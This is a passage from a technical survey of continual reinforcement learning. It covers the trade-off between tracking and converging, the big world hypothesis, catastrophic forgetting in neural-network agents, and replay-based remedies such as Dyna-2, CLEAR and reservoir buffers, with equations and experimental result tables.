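| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The tracker's advantage shrinks as the agent looks less often, because the agent may wander further between looks, making the last colour a poorer guide to the next. The advantage also depends on the step size. A very small step size leaves the prediction near 0.5, while a very large one makes the agent so confident that the extra error when the colour changes outweighs the reduction when it stays the same.

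The fixed rule in the last column assigns a probability of 98%, 94% or 87% to the last observed colour, depending on how often observations occur, and does at least as well as the best tracker. The tracker was in effect using $w$ as a memory of its position, so tracking beats convergence here only among learners that have no other memory.

The agent can learn its step size instead of having a designer choose it. Sutton and colleagues used incremental delta-bar-delta, an algorithm that adjusts $\alpha$ during learning to reduce the loss. Koop found that when the agent looked half the time, $\alpha$ settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that worked best in a separate search of fixed values. Sutton and colleagues report that learning the step size had a large long-term effect in this problem but only a small one in a similar problem where the best strategy was to converge. The step size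 matters less in the long term once a learner has converged, but it continues to affect a tracker for as long as it runs.

### Tracking in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and capture stones by surrounding them. The experiment used a small 5×5 board. Both programs estimated the chance of winning by adding up weights for the local patterns of stones on the board and converting the total to a probability:

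$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i w_i x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if pattern $i$ is on the board and 0 otherwise. Both programs also learned by the same bootstrapping rule, $w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\delta x_i$, where $\delta$ is the gap between the value estimate and its target.

The converging program played 250,000 practice games against itself and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking program started each match game with small random weights. Before every move, it played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. Games on this board are usually decided within 25 moves, so the tracker generally had less practice in total. The programs played 200 games with each set of patterns.

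| Largest pattern | Patterns | Tracker's wins | As Black | As White | Computing minutes per game, tracking / converging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 62.5% | 82% | 43% | 3.5 / 10.1 |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 90% | 71% | 5.7 / 13.8 |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 93% | 80% | 9.1 / 22.2 |

Koop gives an example of how the tracker wins. A stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging program learns a high weight for it. But in one position, Black has to play near a corner to enclose two separate empty points, because a group of stones with two such points can't be captured. A program with only 1×1 patterns can't represent both the usual value of the centre and this exception in one set of weights. The converging program plays in the centre and loses its stones, while the tracker lowers the weight of the centre for this game and plays the winning move.

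The tracker's practice games also let it look ahead from the current position, which the converging program didn't do. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the tracker's gain came from specialised weights and how much came from search. Extra computation can't explain the gain, because the tracker used less than half as much computation as the converging program.

### What the gain depends on

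Koop attributes the gain to two conditions. The learner's capacity must be too limited to represent the full solution, and its experience must have temporal coherence, meaning that nearby moments resemble each other. If the colours of the 20 cells were shuffled at every step, the last look would not help predict the next one, and the best prediction would be 0.5. In Go, one move rarely transforms the position, so weights that suit the current position will probably suit the next.

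When both conditions hold, the learner's best weights keep changing even though the environment doesn't. The tracker faces the same trade-off as a learner that uses a window of recent data, but the data it neglects are still accurate. They describe parts of the environment it isn't currently in, and they become useful again as soon as it returns there.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton (2024) propose that limited capacity is normal. Their big world hypothesis holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their core argument is that more computing power won't close the gap, because the world becomes more complex at the same time. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton also argues that no single agent can match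 the world's complexity because the world contains many other agents. He concludes that an agent needs approximations tuned to the part of the world it is in, and has to keep learning as it moves.

The hypothesis covers only the first of Koop's conditions. Even in a world far larger than the agent, tracking has no advantage if what happens at one moment does not help predict what happens next. Sutton's conclusion depends on the agent staying in one part of the world long enough to learn about it.

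In a talk for the *AI Seminar Series 2023* run by Amii, a Canadian research institute, Javed also argued that algorithms that work well when a network has more parameters than it needs can fail in a big world. He favoured algorithms that learn continually and need little computation.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2023) defines the problem as earning reward while the agent's information capacity, roughly the number of bits it can hold about its past, stays below a cap. Each old fact the agent keeps takes up room that a more useful one could occupy, so forgetting can be part of the best strategy.

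Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such a cap is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. It also limits how much an agent can gain from becoming larger, although scale has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead treat the agent as a program running inside the environment, much as one could build a computer inside a simulated world, so the environment is always larger than the agent.

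They then define a quantity called interactivity, which measures how much the agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

$$\text{Interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a sequence. The score is high when the agent's behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. Since no general method can compute $K$, Lewandowski and colleagues approximate the score as the squared error of a predictor that stops learning now minus the squared error of one that continues learning.

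An agent maximising this score is provably limited by its capacity, and provably does worse if it stops learning. The second result follows almost directly from the score's definition, because a predictor that stops learning scores zero against a frozen copy of itself. The proof therefore shows that maximising this score always requires continual learning, but it doesn't show that earning ordinary rewards does.

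### Whether size or memory removes the gain

A larger network might represent the whole solution and have no need to specialise. Koop accepts this for the Black and White problem, which the agent could solve with a large enough representation of the ring. For the real world, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One argument for the platonic representation hypothesis is that as researchers set more tasks, fewer models can solve all of them. If the hypothesis is right, an agent trained across enough simulated worlds could perform well in the real one without further learning.

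The Go results count against the simplest version of the objection. Increasing the number of patterns from 75 to 178,518 raised the tracker's share of wins from 62.5% to 86.5%. Koop calls this slightly surprising, and suggests that the smallest patterns may have been too crude for even a tracker to find the best moves. All three sets were tiny compared with the roughly 850 billion ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty points on a 5×5 board, so the experiment can't show what happens when capacity is no longer scarce.

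Lewandowski and colleagues also varied capacity, in a test where the agent observes only its own actions. Deep linear networks, which stack layers but can compute only linear functions, sustained higher interactivity when they were larger. Extra depth helped a lot and extra width only slightly. A standard nonlinear network failed to sustain interactivity. Greater capacity increased the benefit of continued learning in this test, but the test rewards continued learning by design, so it is weak evidence about agents with other goals.

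A more serious objection is that a little added memory can make tracking unnecessary. In the ring of 20 cells, remembering a single colour is enough. The interviewer for Sequoia Capital raises a similar point about large language models, which can store facts about a user and adapt to the text of a conversation. Sutton answers that their weights never change, but a fixed rule with memory can adapt without changing its weights.

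Memory helps when an agent lacks information about its current state. The Go programs already received the whole board as input, so more memory wouldn't have helped them. They had trouble estimating the value of a position accurately, and to improve they needed either more capacity or fresh computation on the current position. Later programs such as AlphaZero used both, with a large network whose weights stay fixed during play and a new search before each move.

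### Learners with two speeds

A tracker that discards everything it learned has to start again in each new situation. Koop tested a simple remedy in the Black and White problem by shrinking $w$ towards zero at every step, even when the agent did not look. A weight of zero gives a prediction of 0.5, the long-run average, so the agent's prediction returns to that average as its last observation gets older. This did not help when the agent looked 80% of the time, but it clearly reduced the loss when the agent looked only 20% of the time.

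Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, give the general answer its own set of weights. Their method, Dyna-2, keeps a permanent memory $\theta$ and a transient memory $\bar\theta$, and adds the two to estimate the value of an action:

$$Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta \qquad\qquad \bar Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta + \bar\phi(s,a)^\top\bar\theta$$

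Here $\phi$ and $\bar\phi$ are lists of features, such as the patterns on a Go board. The permanent memory learns from real experience, using only its own estimates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[r + Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]z$$

The trace $z$ spreads each correction over recently active features. The transient memory learns from simulated experience that starts at the current state, using the combined estimates:

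$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \bar\theta + \bar\alpha\left[r + \bar Q(s',a') - \bar Q(s,a)\right]\bar z$$

The agent uses $\bar Q$ to choose its moves and clears the transient memory at the start of each game. Because the transient memory starts from the permanent estimate, it only has to learn how the current situation differs from the average. In Go, for example, the permanent memory learns that a compact triangle of stones is usually a bad shape, and the transient memory can correct this in a position where the triangle is good.

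In the taxi example, a permanent memory that covers both regimes equally would value the motorway at 6, the back streets at 6 and the ring road at 7.5. While the bridge is closed, the transient memory learns corrections of −4, +3 and −0.5, so the taxi takes the back streets. If the taxi clears those corrections when the bridge reopens, it first takes the ring road and earns 8, instead of 3 on the back streets. It still has to relearn that it can now earn 10 on the motorway, because the permanent memory stores an average and not a separate solution for each regime. Unlike a Go program, which can detect the start of a new game, the taxi may also have no signal that the bridge has reopened and that it should clear the corrections.

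Koop reports Silver's results with an early version on a 9×9 board against GnuGo, a standard program, at its weakest setting. The permanent memory alone won 5% of 200 games, the transient memory alone won 18%, and the two together won 32%. In the 2008 experiments, the transient memory alone slightly outperformed UCT, then the leading search method, and the combination clearly outperformed it. UCT learns about each position separately, whereas the transient memory can apply what it learns about a local threat to every position that contains it. After Silver and colleagues added a conventional lookahead search, their program was rated higher on a public Go server than any handcrafted or traditional search program.

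Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same division to continual learning, with a slowly changing permanent value function and a quickly changing transient one. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* extends the idea from two speeds to as many as nine, and its agent stores successor features $\psi$ and reward weights $\mathbf{w}$ instead of value functions. The successor features predict which features of the environment the agent will encounter, with later ones counting for less, and the weights give the reward attached to each feature. The value of an action is then $Q = \psi^\top \mathbf{w}$.

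The method keeps $K$ copies of the parameters that produce $\psi$ and arranges them in a chain. Only the first copy, $\theta_1$, learns directly from experience, by ordinary gradient descent. After each such step, every copy moves towards its neighbours:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \eta_1 g_{1,2}(\theta_2 - \theta_1)$$

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta_k\left[g_{k-1,k}(\theta_{k-1}-\theta_k) + g_{k,k+1}(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)\right]$$

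The last copy follows the second rule with zero in place of its missing neighbour, so it slowly decays. The rates $\eta$ and $g$ become smaller along the chain, so each copy changes more slowly than the one before. For example, suppose $\eta_1 g_{1,2}$ is 0.1, the first two copies of a parameter are both 1.0, and new experience moves the first to 1.5. The second copy then pulls it back to 1.45. A brief change in the environment barely affects the slow copies, while a lasting one gradually moves the whole chain. Unlike Dyna-2, the method does not require deciding when a new situation has begun.

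The experiments used simulated robots whose body mass changed gradually, and rooms whose floors became more or less slippery. Chains of six or nine copies learned better than chains of three. Applying the chain to successor features worked best under moderate and severe changes in mass, but applying it directly to value estimates worked better under mild changes. Methods that reset part of the network to help it learn new things did worse than methods that protected existing knowledge. This counts against relying on fast adaptation alone, although the study judged adaptation by reward and did not measure plasticity directly.

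The chain also multiplies the number of parameters, so its advantage could have come from size. In the study, several single-speed agents were enlarged until they had more parameters than the agent with the chain, but none matched it on a simulated humanoid. The humanoid's mass kept changing, though, so the test doesn't show whether a large enough network would still gain from tracking in a world that stays the same.

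## How training on new data overwrites old behaviour

A learner that is too small to represent its whole environment may have to replace old estimates with new ones. Neural networks also lose old behaviour even when they have spare capacity, because training on one situation changes the network's outputs in others. This interference is the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when the old and new behaviour don't conflict.

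### One update changes many outputs

A table of values holds a separate number for each action in each state, so updating one entry leaves the rest alone. A neural network computes all its values from the same weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, estimate how far an update for one state and action, $(s,a)$, moves the value of another pair, $(\bar s,\bar a)$:

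$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the gap between the target and the current estimate for $(s,a)$. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives how strongly an estimate depends on each weight. If the two estimates depend on different weights, as in a table, the product of the gradients is zero, so updating one does not change the other. If they share weights, updating one usually changes the other too, whether or not that makes it more accurate.

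*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. An agent must walk right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back, and moves right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $o$ is the observation and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The agent has already learned the way back and now has to learn the way out. The table gives a calculated example for $c = 0.5$, with $w$ and $b$ both starting at zero.

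| Training so far | $w$ | $b$ | Goes right on the way out | Goes left on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way back only | −1.2 | −2.4 | 14% | 95% |
| Way back, then way out | −3.12 | 1.44 | 95% | 53% |
| Weights that would solve both | −6 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

After learning the way out, the agent chooses the correct direction on the way back only slightly more often than chance, although two weights are enough to learn both. The training data contained only one observation at a time, so the agent had no reason to prefer $w$, which can treat the two directions differently, over $b$, which treats them the same. The product of the gradients is $1-c^2$, or 0.75 here. At $c = 1$ it is zero, and learning the way out does not affect the way back. At $c = 2$ it is negative, so learning to go right on the way out makes the agent more likely to go left on the way back. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise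 found more forgetting at smaller values of $c$ in their experiments. Forgetting also grew with the distance to the apple, because an agent that rarely reaches the apple rarely practises the way back.

These side effects are surprisingly big in large networks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained two standard agents on Atari games and measured the share of states in which a single update changed the action with the highest estimated value. The share was about 9% for one agent and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000. Even in Pong, where the agent had stopped improving and was arguably playing perfectly, each update changed the top action in about 5% of states. The changes were far smaller when only a linear part of the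 network was still learning.

These agents still play well, so constant change in their outputs is not enough to cause forgetting. An agent that keeps visiting a state keeps collecting data on it, so later updates can correct errors that earlier ones introduced. Once the agent stops visiting a state and has no stored data from it, nothing corrects the errors there. Schaul and colleagues found that the outputs changed just as much when they held the distribution of the training data constant, which suggests that a changing world mostly prevents errors from being corrected rather than causing them.

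### The trap grid

*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-by-three grid to demonstrate the difference between a network and a table. The agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches the exit. In one mode the centre is safe, and the best route goes through it for a return of −3. In the other mode the centre holds a trap with a penalty of 10, and the best route goes around it for a return of −5. The agent observes which mode is in force, so its problem is easier than that of the taxi driver in the earlier example, who can't see whether the bridge is open.

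The grid has no trap for the first 4,000 epochs of training, has one for the next 12,000, and then has none again. In one cell, the agent should go up if the centre is safe and left if it isn't. A network trained with A2C, an on-policy method, learned to go up and lost this behaviour as soon as the trap appeared. When the trap disappeared at epoch 16,000, the agent needed about 2,000 epochs to recover.

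The same method with a table never forgot. The table had 18 rows, one for each cell in each mode, and training with the trap changed only the nine rows for that mode. The network also received the mode as an input, so it could have learned a different response to each. But for 12,000 epochs that input never changed, and the data fitted "go left here" just as well as "go left here when there is a trap". (LCPO, the method that Hamadanian and colleagues propose, recovered almost instantly.)

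A table preserves an old answer only if it stores the new one in a separate row. A table with nine rows, one per cell, would also have had to overwrite its old answer. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2026) trained tabular agents to reach a goal on a graph in as few steps as possible, then trained the same tables on another task. The agents forgot by widely varying amounts, and Graham found no statistically significant evidence that the similarity of the two tasks had an independent effect on forgetting.

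This kind of forgetting can also affect computer systems in use. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulate an online service in which an agent decides how long to wait before sending a slow request to a second server. The best waiting time depends on the workload. When an earlier workload returned, an agent that had kept training in the meantime had forgotten how to handle it. They instead train a separate policy for each workload, which prevents overwriting but requires detecting which workload is present.

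### Conflict between tasks, or forgetting

A network may do poorly on a sequence of tasks because it forgets earlier ones, because the tasks are incompatible, or because it is too small to learn them all. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) set out to separate forgetting from the other two causes. They illustrate the difference with driving. Learning to drive on the right may interfere with learning to drive on the left, but a person can also forget how to drive by not doing it for years.

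The experiment used three tasks in DMLab, a set of simulated 3D environments. It compared separate networks trained on each task, one network trained on all three at once, and one network trained on the tasks in turn, repeating the cycle. The total amount of training experience on each task was the same in every case.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
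| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, tasks in turn | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |

A single network trained on all the tasks at once did as well as three separate networks, or slightly better, so the tasks didn't conflict and the network was large enough for all of them. Training on the tasks one after another lowered the scores by 38% to 45% compared with separate networks, although it differed from training on them all at once only in the order of the data.

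These scores are averages over the whole of training, including periods when the network was training on other tasks, so they are a poor measure of the agent's final performance. Starting a task late also lowers its average. But the learning curves show the forgetting directly, since performance on a task fell immediately whenever training moved to another. Mixing in stored experience, as the CLEAR method of Rolnick and colleagues does, recovered most of the lost performance.

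In November 2026, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues reached the same conclusion with tasks that look almost identical. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, for 500,000 steps each. They compared PPO, an on-policy method, SAC, an off-policy method with a replay buffer, and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. PPO and Drama quickly lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces when the task changed to diagonal ones. When one of the four tasks was instead chosen at random for each episode, all three methods did about as well as agents trained on a single task.

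SAC kept its skill at perpendicular parking until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer held a million transitions, so by then newer data had replaced half of the perpendicular parking data, and the rest made up about a quarter of the buffer. Replay delayed forgetting by keeping the old task in the training data, but this protection weakened as the old data were replaced.

Nolle and colleagues also tried to protect PPO without old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones:

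$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of a weight after the earlier tasks, $F_i$ its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in success on each earlier task from the end of its own training to the end of the sequence. Backward transfer was −0.904 without EWC, a drop in success of about 90 percentage points, and −0.764 with the best EWC settings they tried. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 didn't reduce forgetting, and it halved the small benefit that earlier tasks brought to later ones.

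### Forgetting inside a single task

An agent can stop encountering part of a task even when the task doesn't change. A long video game contains many situations, and practising one may overwrite the agent's behaviour in another.

Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, tested for this overwriting in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps. Their agent reached a score of 6,600 and then stopped improving. They trained a second agent, with the same design but separate weights, that began every game where the first one got stuck. It scored up to 14,500. The first agent's replay buffer already contained experience from beyond that point, so a lack of exploration wasn't the obstacle. The first agent apparently couldn't learn the later part of the game without damaging its play in the earlier part.

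Across the full set of Atari games, adding a second agent raised the median score by 25%, compared with 3.3% for training one agent twice as long and 7.4% for doubling the size of the network. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a second agent, because that agent starts from the best position the first one reached and never has to get there itself. More direct evidence comes from training on one segment of a game and measuring the prediction errors in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others, whereas in Pong it usually reduced them. Designers accept the interference that shared weights can cause because sharing can also improve predictions in other segments.

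Wołczyk and colleagues study the same problem in agents that start with useful skills. They divide a task into close states, which the agent visits from the beginning, and far states, which it can reach only after it has learned to handle the close ones. In a state coverage gap, the agent has mastered the far states in earlier training but not the close ones. While it learns the close states, it gets no data from the far ones, so it forgets how to handle them before it reaches them and loses the benefit of its earlier training.

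One test required a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The agent could already do the last two. Its success rate at pushing the object around the wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps of further training, and overall it learned no faster than an agent trained from scratch. When the same two skills came first in the sequence, the agent didn't forget them, and ordinary training worked as well as methods designed to preserve skills. Larger networks didn't reliably prevent forgetting in these tests.

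Wołczyk and colleagues took an agent trained only on the part of Montezuma's Revenge from the seventh room onwards and trained it on the whole game. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the seventh room again, but never returned to its original level.

This can happen even when the agent is decent at the early states. In NetHack, a game of randomly generated dungeons, Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network trained to imitate an expert program. The network was a decent copy, but because of small mistakes it rarely left the first level, so further training rarely included the deeper ones. They call this an imperfect cloning gap.

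| Training in NetHack | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 647 |
| The same, with EWC | 3,976 |
| The same, with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| The same, with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning erased nearly all the benefit of the earlier training. Behavioural cloning and kickstarting both penalise the agent for choosing actions differently from a reference policy. Behavioural cloning does this in states stored from the earlier training, while kickstarting does it in the states the agent now visits. The runs with these penalties also had a bonus for random behaviour switched off, so the penalties may not account for the whole improvement.

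The right remedy depends on which states the original policy handles well. Kickstarting suits NetHack, where the original policy is reasonable almost everywhere. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot tasks because it made the agent copy the original policy in early states that the policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning worked there because it left the agent free to learn in the early states while it kept rehearsing the later ones. On the robot tasks, the agent trained with behavioural cloning completed all four stages 80% of the time. Storing only 100 samples preserved most of the benefit, though performance dipped more at first. Either method can hold an agent back if the original policy is poor.

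### When the old data are still there

An agent can forget a task even when it keeps all its experience, so missing data is not the only cause of forgetting. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested this on small grid puzzles with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment (the world model) and trains its policy (the actor) on experience the model generates. When the agent kept no old data, its return on a first task fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27 after it trained on a second. When it kept every transition across a sequence of four tasks, the agent retained three, but its return on the other fell to between 0.25 and 0.51.

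The world model still predicted that task's rewards as well as it had during training, so only the actor had lost the skill. Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor on imagined experience alone. Reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but imitating the best imagined attempts restored it in all of them. Old data may therefore not correct the policy if the learning method doesn't turn them into stable behaviour. The experiment tested one fairly small agent, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

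Nijjer also tried freezing the actor while the world model kept learning, but the return on the old task still fell to almost zero. The actor's weights hadn't changed, but the world model, which supplies the actor's inputs, had changed how it encoded them. Protecting part of a network doesn't help much if the parts that supply its inputs keep changing.

Starting with a more capable network hasn't removed the problem. *ACCRUE* (2026) tests robots that build on GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained model for robot control. With ordinary experience replay, the average success rate at the end of a sequence of tasks was 61%, compared with 96% for a method designed to prevent forgetting. In *CRoSS* (2026), a standard agent learned each simulated reaching task perfectly when trained on it alone, but its accuracy fell steadily as it was given more tasks in sequence.

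Studies differ on how much reinforcement learning makes language models forget. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues in which online reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training that reached the same performance on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods when models that handle both images and text learn a series of tasks. These findings are compatible, because a method that causes less forgetting than supervised training can still cause a lot.

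### When forgetting costs nothing

In the trap grid, forgetting hurt the agent's performance only after epoch 16,000, when the trap disappeared. If the trap had stayed permanently, losing the earlier behaviour would have done no harm. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines forgetting as losing information that would have helped to predict the future. Most benchmarks instead test agents on past tasks, whether or not those tasks will return.

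*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares agents with small and large memories on a series of prediction problems, each using a different permutation of the data. The agent with the small memory forgot old permutations much faster, but both agents performed about equally well when old permutations never came back. When some did come back, an agent that erased everything after each permutation could also do well if relearning took little time compared with how long each permutation lasted. The forgetful taxi loses 140 each time the bridge reopens, which is 1.4% of what it could earn if the bridge stays open for 1,000 trips, and 70% if it closes again after 20.

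Even if an old task never returns, parts of it may be useful in other tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues erased the last layer of their robot agent's networks before further training, which removed the old behaviour but kept the features the networks had learned. With EWC or behavioural cloning, the agent still learned faster than one that started from random weights. Forgetting is therefore harmless only if later tasks require neither the old behaviour nor anything the agent learned in acquiring it.

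An agent may also be unable to tell which skills it will need later. NetHack contains a puzzle level called Sokoban that gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment for the rest of the game. Ordinary training replaced the skill of solving it with behaviour that was rewarded sooner, because the skill did not add to the rewards the agent was collecting at the time.

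## Mixing old experience into training

In the parking experiment, an ordinary replay buffer protected an old skill only until newer data had replaced much of the old data. How well replay protects old skills depends on which transitions the agent stores, how often it samples old and new ones, and which loss it applies to the old ones. A designer can choose each of these separately.

The first two settings control the age of the training data. An agent can use a reservoir buffer, which holds a uniform random sample of its whole history, instead of storing only the newest transitions. It gives each new transition a random number and keeps those with the highest numbers, so a transition's chance of being kept doesn't depend on when it arrived. The table lists calculated ages for an agent that has taken 10 million steps and can store 1 million transitions.

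| What the agent stores | What it trains on | Average age in steps | Share from the first million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest million | The buffer | 0.5 million | 0% |
| Reservoir of a million | The buffer | 5 million | 10% |
| Reservoir of a million | Half new data, half the buffer | 2.5 million | 5% |
| Newest half million and a reservoir of half a million | Half from each | 2.6 million | 5% |

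### CLEAR

CLEAR, the method that Rolnick and colleagues propose, normally trains on equal amounts of new data and data from a reservoir buffer. It uses an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and a value function together. Old policies chose the replayed actions, so CLEAR corrects for the difference with V-Trace, an algorithm that other researchers had designed for the short delays that occur when many computers train one agent. The correction compares the probability of an action under the current policy $\pi$ with its probability under the old policy $\mu$:

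$$\rho_t = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{\mu(a_t|h_t)}\right) \qquad c_t = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_t|h_t)}{\mu(a_t|h_t)}\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal state, and $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$ are fixed caps. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.8 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.2, the weight is 0.25. If the probabilities are swapped, the ratio is 4, and a cap of 1 reduces it to 1. Without a cap, a few actions that the old policy rarely took could dominate training.

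The target for the value of a state combines the next $n$ steps:

$$v_t = V(h_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\,C_k\,\rho_{t+k}\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Here $\delta_{t+k}$ is the usual gap, at step $t+k$, between a bootstrapped target and the current estimate. $C_k$ is the product of the first $k$ weights, $c_t c_{t+1}\cdots c_{t+k-1}$, with $C_0 = 1$. It reduces the influence of later steps that the current policy would have been unlikely to reach. After five steps with a ratio of 0.5 each, the product is about 0.03, so the agent learns little from later steps. Minimizing the loss $-\rho_t\log\pi(a_t|h_t)\left[r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-V(h_t)\right]$ then makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

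CLEAR applies these losses to new and old data alike. On replayed data it adds two cloning losses, which hold the policy and the value estimate near their past outputs:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a|h_t)\log\frac{\mu(a|h_t)}{\pi(a|h_t)} \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \left(V(h_t)-V_{\text{replay}}(h_t)\right)^2$$

The buffer therefore has to store the old policy's probabilities and value estimates as well as its actions and rewards. The policy-cloning loss grows without limit as the current policy's probability of taking a formerly common action approaches zero, so the agent can't easily abandon old behaviour. The cloning losses have weights of 0.01 and 0.005, compared with 1 for the main policy loss. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the cloning losses also keep the ratios $\pi/\mu$ close to 1, which makes the off-policy correction less noisy.

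They tested CLEAR on the three rotating DMLab tasks described earlier. The scores are again averages over the whole of training.

| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting in rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| A quarter replay | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| Half replay | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Half replay, no cloning losses | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
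| Replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |

When replay made up half of the training data, the agent beat the separate network on the exploration task and closed about four-fifths of the gap on the other two. Using a quarter replay worked nearly as well on this measure, though the learning curves still showed some forgetting. Most of the benefit came from replay, since removing the cloning losses reduced performance much less than removing the old data.

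Replay alone also prevented forgetting, and scores on each task kept rising even while the agent was acting in another. But the agent learned the keys-and-doors task much more slowly. Rolnick and colleagues showed why by inserting a fourth task, the probe, at different points in the rotation. The agent learned the probe equally well at every point with half replay, but with replay only it did markedly worse the later the probe appeared.

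The reason is that old experience dilutes new experience in a reservoir. If an agent spends a million steps on a new task after 9 million on others, the new task makes up 10% of the reservoir. An agent that trains only on the reservoir spends 10% of its training on the new task, while one that draws half its data from current experience and half from the reservoir spends 55%. If the new task comes after 99 million steps on others, the shares are 1% and about 50%.

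The buffer can be much smaller than the history. In a run of 900 million frames, Rolnick and colleagues reduced the buffer from 450 million frames to 5 million, and the average scores barely changed (30.33, 8.00 and 18.07). The curves showed slightly more forgetting, perhaps because the agent trained so often on the same few examples that it overfitted to them.

On a sequence of Atari games, CLEAR with replay as a quarter of its training data did much better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress, another method that protects important weights. Unlike CLEAR, both of those methods need a signal when the task changes. An agent with no protection against forgetting forgot badly but relearned so fast that its average score was higher than EWC's on some games.

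### Buffer size in a fixed environment

Storing more data can slow learning even when all of it is still accurate. The deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network and made replay standard, typically trains on 32 transitions after every four steps. Once the buffer is full, DQN therefore uses each transition eight times on average, whatever the buffer's size. A buffer of a million transitions spreads those eight uses over a million steps, so the agent waits about 125,000 steps on average before it first learns from a new transition. With a buffer of 10,000, it waits about 1,250. A larger buffer also contains more data from older policies, so the agent spends more of its updates on situations it no longer meets. However, a very small buffer can't hold data from enough different situations.

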